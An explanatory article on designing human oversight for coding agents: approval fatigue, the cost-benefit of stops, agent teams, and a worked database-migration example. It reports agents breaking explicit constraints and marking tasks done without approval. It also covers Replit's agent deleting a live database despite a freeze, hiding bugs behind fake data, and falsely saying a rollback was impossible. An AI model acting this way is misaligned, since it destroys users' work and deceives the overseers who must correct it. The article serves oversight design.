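One person often runs several software agents at once. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who do this with coding agents for *ParallelPilot*, and eight of them usually ran three. Each of those agents gets about a third of one person's attention, a twelfth of what IHMC's robot had.

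A person's attention runs out quickly. If three agents each need a four-minute decision every 15 minutes, they take up 48 minutes of every hour. The developers missed agents that were stuck or waiting for an answer, and lost track of which agent was doing what.

Long and colleagues then built a planning tool and a dashboard, and tested them with 16 developers on short coding tasks. The developers got through work at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest moment, on average. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. A better overview may therefore let people run more agents without making each intervention more effective.

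### How people oversee agents in practice

Few developers watch an agent closely while it works. Most of the 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run, and did most of their checking afterwards. They tended to give agents small, quick tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch.

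Some of the developers interviewed found it hard to redirect an agent that had gone wrong. One said that a redirected agent doesn't get back on track, so they stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Corrections after the run also took a lot of work, because the agent might change other parts of the code and the developer would have to review everything again. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025, so current agents may respond better.

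People step in more often when they can easily see the work. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, gave ten designers an agent that worked beside them in the design program Figma. It made its changes on the shared canvas one at a time, and could adapt when a designer edited the same page. The researchers analysed 214 turns, each consisting of a request and the agent's work on it:

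| What the designer did while the agent worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Left it alone and did something else | 70.1% |
| Watched it | 68.7% |
| Worked on the same design alongside it | 31.8% |
| Gave it further instructions or a new task | 28.5% |
| Stopped it | 8.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because designers often did several of these things in one turn. They always watched before they stepped in. Sometimes they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was doing poor work, and sometimes because its unfinished design gave them a new idea.

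Designers who didn't yet know what the agent could do often watched until the end without intervening, even when they had a reason to. New users may therefore be the least likely to stop an agent, although they probably need to most. The study was small and looked at work where mistakes have minor consequences. A misplaced button is also much easier to spot than a bad change in one of 40 files.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a similar effect of experience among Claude Code users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

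Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but someone who approves every action also has less reason to interrupt. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real coding sessions for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown that the developer objected to. They found 16,118 episodes. The record shows how the problem was resolved in only 1,504 of them (9.33%), and the user had to correct the problem in 91.49% of those 1,504.

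In 91.49% of those 1,504 episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. These figures don't measure how often agents catch their own mistakes, because a mistake that the agent fixed before anyone objected wouldn't count as an episode.

The study is more useful for judging how much harm mistakes do. In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only time, effort or trust. Just 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as deleting work that the developer hadn't saved to the project's history. Because the losses are so uneven, it makes little sense for an agent to stop equally often at every kind of step.

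### When is a stop worth its cost?

A simple rule is that a stop is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the step is wrong, *d* is the chance that the reviewer notices, *L* is the loss avoided by noticing now, and *c* is the cost of the stop. The left side is the average loss that the stop prevents.

Suppose 5% of steps are wrong, the reviewer notices 60% of the errors, and a stop costs $5 of the reviewer's time. If an error would cause a $2,000 loss, the stop prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $60, so it is well worth $5. If an error would cost only $20, the stop prevents an average loss of 60 cents, so the agent should carry on. The break-even loss is $5 / (0.05 × 0.6), or about $167.

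*L* is only the loss the person avoids by noticing a mistake now instead of later. For a badly edited file, it might be almost zero if tests will catch the error in ten minutes and the harness has kept a copy. For a settled payment, it could be the full amount. *L* can also grow as the agent builds on a mistake, so an early stop may be worthwhile even when the step itself is harmless.

Designers can estimate *p* from their own records. Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 turns when developers used agents from the command line, and about 13 when they used them in a code editor. These figures are only rough guides to *p*, because one turn can contain many actions and developers don't object to every mistake.

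The chance of noticing a mistake should be estimated as carefully as the size of the loss. Suppose losing Grigorev's database would have cost $50,000. At *p* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.6, a stop before the destroy command would be worth $1,500. But he had found the agent's argument for the command logical. If a bare approval prompt had given him only a 2% chance of noticing the mistake, the stop would have been worth $50, which is still more than $5. Most of the stop's value would therefore have depended on showing him the list of what the command would delete.

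### How approval fatigue changes the sums

People pay less attention to approval prompts when they see many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine. A test with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

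The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With *p* and *c* as before, the break-even loss rises steeply:

| Chance that the reviewer notices (*d*) | Smallest loss that justifies a $5 stop |
|---|---|
| 60% (the example above) | $167 |
| 17% (early in a session) | $588 |
| 13.6% (average in the test) | $735 |
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | $2,000 |

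The stop that was worth $60 therefore only breaks even with a tired reviewer. People may be more careful with their own projects than these testers, who had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment. Part of the drop may also have come from people who click quickly and so get through more prompts. Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces the prompts, but even if reviewers caught dangerous commands at twice the reported rates, they would still miss most of them.

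Fatigue also means that designers can't judge each stop separately. A reflexive click costs far less than $5, perhaps 10 cents, so at *d* = 0.05 a prompt pays for itself when the possible loss is above $40. A designer could approve dozens of prompts on that basis. But if those prompts lower *d* from 17% to 5% just before a command that could cause a $20,000 loss, the protection at that command falls by $120, from $170 to $50. The cost of each routine prompt should include its share of that $120.

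Anthropic's replacement is an automatic check of every tool call, which became the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test, and its performance didn't decline during a session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that frequent prompts don't keep people safe, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This reduces *L*, so it helps even when both the check and the person miss a mistake.

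People aren't a very good backup for the check either. Testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. If the check removes 89% of the errors and a person notices 5% of the rest, a $5 stop is worthwhile only for losses above 5 / (0.05 × 0.11 × 0.05), or about $18,000. If a better display raised *d*, the share of errors a person notices, to 60%, the threshold would fall to about $1,500. Designers who add an automatic check should therefore keep a few stops for the most damaging actions and make those stops much more informative. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

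### Who should decide when to stop?

With a *fixed approval point*, the harness always stops the agent before a certain kind of action. This works even if the agent is confidently wrong and the person isn't watching. The evidence from permission prompts is poor, but a fixed point can also be the approval of a plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than errors, but people evidently engage more with a plan, and rejecting one before the work starts wastes very little work.

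An *agent that decides when to ask* can stop mainly at steps where mistakes are likely. If 30% of the steps it asks about would otherwise go wrong, compared with 5% of all steps, the break-even loss for a $5 stop falls from $167 to about $28 at *d* = 0.6.

Anthropic's usage data give this approach some support. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asks more often than people interrupt it. Claude most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval before acting. People made 32% of their interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, some of which Claude might have obtained earlier by asking a better question.

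However, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. An agent also can't ask about a mistake it doesn't recognise, as with Fong's robot and the glass door. It may not stop even when told to. The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38% of Tang and colleagues' episodes. Some agents marked tasks as done without getting the approval the developer required, while others kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to.

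*Interruption at the person's initiative* is the only one of these methods that can add information neither the agent nor the harness could have, such as a change of mind. But it only works if somebody is watching. Tang and colleagues cite a study in which users interrupted an agent mid-turn in 5% of interactions but objected to its output in 41% of turns. Most objections apparently came after the agent had finished, when a badly designed web page can still be fixed but it is too late to stop the agent from deleting a database.

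It therefore makes sense to set fixed stopping points for the few actions that could cause large, lasting losses, and to let the agent ask when goals or choices are unclear. The person should be able to interrupt at any time, but the design shouldn't depend on them doing so.

### Who stops a team of agents?

*The Work Behind Delegation*, a study of public Reddit discussions, found that developers also hand some of the supervision to other agents. This saves the person's attention, but several agents working together may each treat a problem as someone else's responsibility.

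*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

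No program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that treated 27 of them and nobody else would cost

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents had to choose a compromise, and the teams usually chose one that missed more cases than the single agent's did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the difference was only about one point. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. Designers therefore can't predict how safely a team will behave by testing only a single agent or a single task.

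Diffusion of responsibility seems to have been the main cause on the sepsis task. Agents in a team kept to their own parts, so they were less likely to test the whole program, discover that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to about four points. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

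Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the teams. These are the average gains on the sepsis task over an unchanged team:

| Change | Additional cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| A safety document written by the manager | 15.2 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 |
| Both the document and the lead | 31.8 |

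The safety lead was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could edit any file to fix problems. Having a safety lead helped on average, but unevenly across models, and combining it with the document was the most reliable option. The group chat helped with some models but not others. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

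Requiring programmers to report any safety concern to the manager did not help either. Similarly, a rule that agents stop for a person whenever they see a problem fails if no agent is looking for problems. A harness could instead require the safety lead to test the combined system before the team stops for approval. The person would then make one decision about the whole system. Eight separate stops would cost $40 at $5 each and might not reveal how the parts fail together.

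That arrangement is untested, since the teams had no human member and every agent was a Claude model. A lead that can edit any file could also do more damage if it made a mistake. No agent could settle how much money detecting one more case was worth. The conflict between the two goals was already clear from the costs and the number of patients with sepsis, so an agent could have asked a person to choose between them before anyone wrote any code.

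## What does an interdependence analysis of a software agent look like?

Suppose a company that delivers vegetable boxes has 200,000 customers. Its database stores each customer's address as one line of text, and the company wants separate fields for the street, town, postcode and country. A software agent has to move the records to a new table with these fields while customers keep ordering. The company, its figures and the ratings below are made up for illustration.

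The agent reads the code that uses the addresses, drafts a plan, writes the conversion, tries it on a copy of the database, and checks the result. It then runs the conversion on the live data in 20 batches of 10,000 records, updates the application to use the new table, and deletes the old table. The user is an engineer at the company who knows the application well but rarely changes a live database.

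### Rating the agent's work and the user's help

As before, yellow concerns reliability, and orange means that help is required.

| Step | Agent performs | User supports |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Yellow: can search every file, but not programs kept elsewhere | Yellow: knows some of those programs |
| Draft the plan | Orange: can't settle what the company needs | Orange: has to settle it |
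| Write the conversion | Yellow: may write plausible code that distorts some addresses | Yellow: can supply awkward addresses |
| Try it on a copy | Green: only has to run the program, and a failure harms nobody | Red: can't improve the run by watching |
| Check the result | Yellow: may repeat the misunderstanding that caused an error | Yellow: can recognise a wrong address that looks valid |
| Run it in batches | Yellow: may meet live data that the copy didn't contain | Yellow between batches, red during one |
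| Update the application | Yellow: may miss a page that uses the old table | Yellow: can try the most important pages |
| Delete the old table | Orange: can run the command, but can't know who still needs the table | Orange: has to find out from colleagues |

Research on a related job supports the yellow rating for writing the conversion. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) tested an agent that translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. The agent's work passed on 91.9% of tasks, but most tasks got only static checks, which examine code without running it. Code can closely resemble a correct version and still behave differently. In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026), a program that copied the nearest known example did better than every system based on a language model. If the company has an earlier conversion that worked,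 the user should give it to the agent.

The user is marked red during a batch because a batch takes about 20 seconds and the user would need several minutes to judge the data.

Deleting the table competently includes knowing that nobody needs it any more. A designer might easily overlook this and colour the step green, because the deletion itself takes a single command. In this example, the accounts department has its own program that reads the old table once a month to print invoices. The agent can't find that program in the project's code, and the user has forgotten about it.

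### Reversing the roles

| Step | User performs | Agent supports |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Yellow: may overlook some of 400 files | Yellow: can list every mention of the table |
| Draft the plan | Yellow: may forget that customers will change their addresses during the move | Yellow: can point out missing steps |
| Write the conversion | Yellow: may mishandle unfamiliar address formats | Yellow: can test many formats |
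| Try it on a copy | Green: can run the program | Green: can set up the copy faster |
| Check the result | Yellow: can read only a sample | Yellow: can compare all 200,000 records |
| Run it in batches | Yellow: may skip or repeat a batch | Yellow: can keep count |
| Update the application | Yellow: may overlook a page | Yellow: can find remaining uses of the old table |
| Delete the old table | Yellow: can ask colleagues, but may not think of every program | Yellow: can list the programs that have read the table recently |

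This half of the analysis changes who should delete the table. The agent can't do it competently without the user. The user can do it alone, but the agent's list would make the decision safer, so the user should perform this step with the agent as supporter.

It also shows why the user shouldn't check the result alone. If 200 of the 200,000 addresses are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of containing none of them.

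### From colours to requirements

The user can contribute more by supplying difficult addresses and looking at what the conversion code does to them than by reading the code, so the design doesn't require the user to read it.

To help with checking, the user has to see each converted address next to the original (observability). The wrong ones would be hard to find in a list of all 200,000 pairs, so ordinary software should compare every record and put the doubtful ones first. The user's verdict has to change the conversion (directability), and the user has to be able to rely on the agent not to start the live run while an address is still marked as wrong (predictability). A review page can meet all three requirements if marking an address as wrong locks the live run until the agent has corrected the conversion and tried it again.

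The same reasoning gives the requirements for the other relationships:

| Relationship | Observability | Predictability | Directability | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User names programs the agent can't see | The programs found so far | The agent asks before it plans | The user can add programs | An editable list in the plan |
| User settles the company's choices | Each choice and its effect | The agent keeps to the plan or asks again | The user can change or reject the plan | Compulsory questions, and a harness that blocks commands outside the plan |
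| User supplies difficult addresses and checks the results | Original and converted addresses | No live run while one is marked as wrong | A mark sends the agent back to the conversion | The review page |
| User decides whether the batches continue | Records converted, rejected and remaining | The agent pauses if a batch rejects more than ten records | The user can pause, change and resume | A progress panel with a pause button |
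| User tries the updated application | A private version that uses the new table | Customers stay on the old table until the user agrees | The user can switch in either direction | A setting that selects the table, and code that writes every change to both |
| Agent helps the user delete the old table | The programs that have read it recently | Only the user deletes it | The agent can warn, and the user can postpone | A deletion screen with the list, and an agent account without permission to delete |

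Two of these mechanisms, the blocked commands and the agent's limited account, work even if the agent ignores its instructions.

### Where the user can step in

The requirements lead to a list of inspection, interruption and redirection points:

| Place in the run | What the user can inspect | What a stop leaves behind | What the user can change | Does the agent wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the plan | Steps, choices and known programs | No changes | Anything | Yes |
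| After the check on the copy | Original and converted addresses | A copy that the user can discard | The plan or the conversion | Yes |
| Between batches | Progress and rejected records | Complete batches in a table that customers don't use yet | The plan, the conversion or the next batch | Only if the user or a failed check pauses it |
| During a batch | Progress | No stop here: it takes effect after the batch | Nothing until the batch ends | No |
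| Before the application switches | The private version | Both tables, with customers on the old one | Individual pages or the time of the switch | Yes |
| Before deletion | Programs that still read the old table | Both tables, up to date | The length of the wait, or which table customers use | Yes, for at least 35 days |

An interruption must not stop a batch partway, because nobody would know which of the 10,000 records the agent had converted. The harness therefore runs each batch as a *transaction*, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. If the user presses pause during a batch, the harness lets that batch finish and holds the next one. If a batch fails, the database undoes its changes.

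The harness also stores the batch's number in the same transaction. If the connection drops just as a batch ends, the stored number shows whether the batch took effect, so the agent neither repeats it nor skips it.

The wait before deletion lasts 35 days so that every monthly program runs at least once. When the invoice program reads the old table, the program appears on the agent's list, and the user can have it updated. A backup may not last long enough to replace this wait. For example, customers on the Core plan of the coding platform Replit can restore a live database only from the last seven days of its history, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. However, the company has to protect a second copy of its customers' personal data during the wait.

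### A new requirement after the third batch

The plan included a question for the user about what to do with text that fits none of the four address fields, and the user agreed to drop that text. The agent has converted three batches when the delivery manager mentions that many customers use the address line for notes to the driver, such as "use the side gate". The user tells the agent to keep these notes.

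The harness holds back the fourth batch. The progress panel shows that the new table contains 30,000 records, that 170,000 remain, and that customers still use the old table. The agent restates the whole request, which is now to split each address into four fields and put any remaining text in a fifth. The user confirms it.

The agent could add the missing notes to the 30,000 finished records, or it could empty the new table and start again. Starting again is the better choice here because it wastes only about a minute of computing, since each batch took 20 seconds. Adding the notes would require a second program, which would also have to handle customers who changed their addresses after their batch ran.

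But emptying a table is dangerous, because the same command aimed at the old table would delete every customer's address. The agent's account can only read the old table, so that mistake would only produce an error.

The harness also has to return the code and the data to matching states. Replit's rollback, for example, leaves the database unchanged by default. A rollback like that would restore the agent's earlier code but leave the 30,000 records without notes in the new table.

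The user's earlier approvals no longer count, because the conversion has changed. The agent revises the plan and tries the new conversion on a fresh copy. Suppose it has allowed 100 characters for notes, and the trial rejects 40 notes for being too long. The agent enlarges the field and tries again. The user then checks a selection of addresses with notes, and the live run restarts at the first batch.

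The same request would have been harder to meet after the application had switched, because customers would have been entering addresses in a form with no notes field. After deletion, the old notes would have existed only in backups, if at all.

### Letting the agent run unattended

Suppose the agent does several such jobs well, so the team lets it run all eight steps unattended and gives it permission to delete tables. The team has to go back to the interdependence analysis table to evaluate these changes.

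The agent is as capable as before, but every cell for the user as supporter turns red. Five steps now have an unreliable performer and no helper. Planning and deletion lack the help they require. Only the trial on the copy is unaffected. All six chosen relationships disappear, even if their mechanisms remain. For instance, the review page may still list doubtful addresses, but nobody looks at it before the live run.

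IHMC's first script had the same fault, since it gave the operator no chance to check the grasp. Here, the agent might convert "Flat 3, 12 Mill Lane" to "3 Mill Lane", write a check based on the same misunderstanding, and pass the result. It would then switch the application and delete the old table that evening. The company would find out when vegetable boxes arrived at the wrong houses, after the original addresses were gone. The invoice program would fail at the end of the month.

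The team can prevent this without restoring every stop. The agent can work unattended up to the check on the copy, because none of those steps changes live data. The user can review the plan and the converted addresses together the next morning, and a bad plan wastes only a night of computing. The batches can then run unattended too, as long as the automatic pause stays on and customers still use the old table. The team should keep the stops before the switch and before deletion.

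### Comparison with prompts and a stop button

Suppose the original specification has four required reviews and the whole job takes 120 tool calls. The alternatives are to approve every command or to rely on a stop button alone:

| Situation | Specification | Approving every command | Stop button alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run goes smoothly | Four reviews | 120 prompts | No required work |
| The conversion misreads some addresses | The user sees doubtful addresses first | The user sees the command but not its effect on the addresses | The user has to go looking |
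| A requirement changes after the third batch | The agent plans again from a known state | The user can reject the fourth batch and explain, but has to work out what to redo | The user can stop the agent but not redirect it |
| The user wants to stop during a batch | The stop waits for the batch to end | The user can refuse the next batch | The stop may leave a batch half finished |
| The agent tries to delete the old table early | The agent lacks permission | The user has to notice the command | The user has to react in time |

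The specification may not save the user any time. Four reviews of ten minutes each take 40 minutes, while 120 prompts at 15 seconds each take 30. But the user spends that time on decisions where their help matters. Deletion comes at the end of the job, when someone approving every command would already have seen more than 100 prompts. After that many prompts in Anthropic's test, people were missing nearly all the dangerous commands.

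People also switch the prompts off. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who did this because routine confirmations interrupted their work. Two of their agents later deleted tables in live systems. The deletions did no harm because the tables were temporary and the developers intended to rebuild them, but no separate safeguard would have stopped the agents from deleting something valuable.

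A person can easily press a stop button too late. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a report from spring 2026 that an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds. Few people could read a command, understand it and stop it that quickly, even if they were watching.

This comparison is based on reasoning, because nobody appears to have tested the three designs against each other. For related safeguards such as isolating agents, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* found only incident reports and accounts from individual organisations, with no controlled comparison.

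An experienced database engineer would probably have chosen many of the same safeguards without an interdependence table. Tianzhou (2026), who builds database tools, says in *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* that engineers have applied such controls to people for years. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have invented their robot controls without Coactive Design. In this example, the table is most useful for finding where the user's knowledge matters, such as in deciding what to do with leftover text. For test data that a script can rebuild in a minute, a stop button would be enough and the analysis wouldn't be worth the effort.

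### Replit's deletion of a production database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent about nine days building an app by telling the agent what he wanted. SaaStr says the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the project's instruction file told the agent to change nothing without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. But the freeze was only an instruction to the model. Replit used the same database for previews, tests and the live app, so the agent could reach the live data during development.

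Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, and he called this unacceptable, according to Fortune (2025). The immediate cause is less certain. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had "panicked" because the database "appeared empty", and had run "db:push" without permission. Prisma, which makes database tools, explains that push commands update a database to match the layout in the code and are intended for development.

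Such a command can delete tables, but it can't have emptied the database if the database was already empty. The agent may have misread the result of a query, or an earlier action may have removed the data. The published evidence doesn't show what happened, because it consists largely of Lemkin's screenshots and the agent's explanations. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) had to reconstruct the run from public reports, so the "DROP DATABASE" command in its data doesn't come from a log. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) argues that investigators of such cases must rely on logs, backups and the state of the database, not on the agent's account.

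The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The rollback worked, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. The app was only a demonstration, and heise reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

### Which rows would have exposed the risk?

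In the row for trying changes on a copy, the agent's green rating is right only if a failed trial harms nobody, which was false when trials and customers used the same database. Replit's designers could have caught this from the row because they knew how Replit worked, but Lemkin probably couldn't have, since SaaStr says it never thought the databases would be the same.

The row for checking the result would have exposed another problem. Before the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind fake data and false reports, including one about a test. A yellow rating for the agent's checks would have given designers a reason to use ordinary software to run the tests and display the results.

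The deletion row in the analysis would have helped only if the designers had sorted commands by effect. Lemkin's agent had no planned step called "delete the old table". Its push command looked like part of updating the application, which the analysis rates yellow, suggesting a broken page at worst. Tianzhou's company sells safeguards that read the database commands themselves, but he is right that a safeguard has to do this, because a push can contain commands that delete tables.

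The rows for reading the code, writing the conversion, running batches and planning would have shown little. Lemkin had already made the most important decision, that the agent should change nothing without permission. The agent could presumably ask for permission, but the colours don't show whether it would.

None of the eight rows covers recovery, so the table would also have missed the agent's false claim that the data was gone for good. The vegetable-box example needs a ninth row, "restore the old records". The agent would be yellow as performer because it may be wrong about which backups exist. The user would be yellow as supporter because they can check the documentation and test a backup. Both would still be yellow with the roles reversed, since the user may choose the wrong backup and the agent can compare the restored records with the originals. Before the first batch, the user should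 restore a backup to a separate database and confirm that the addresses are there.

Replit has since adopted several controls like those in the example. It now prevents the agent from modifying the production database and gives it a read-only copy of the data. When a user publishes a new version, Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a converted copy, and applies the changes only after approval. Users can still lose data at this stage if they rename a column and don't confirm the rename when asked, because Replit then deletes the column's data. The approval screen needs to make that consequence clear.
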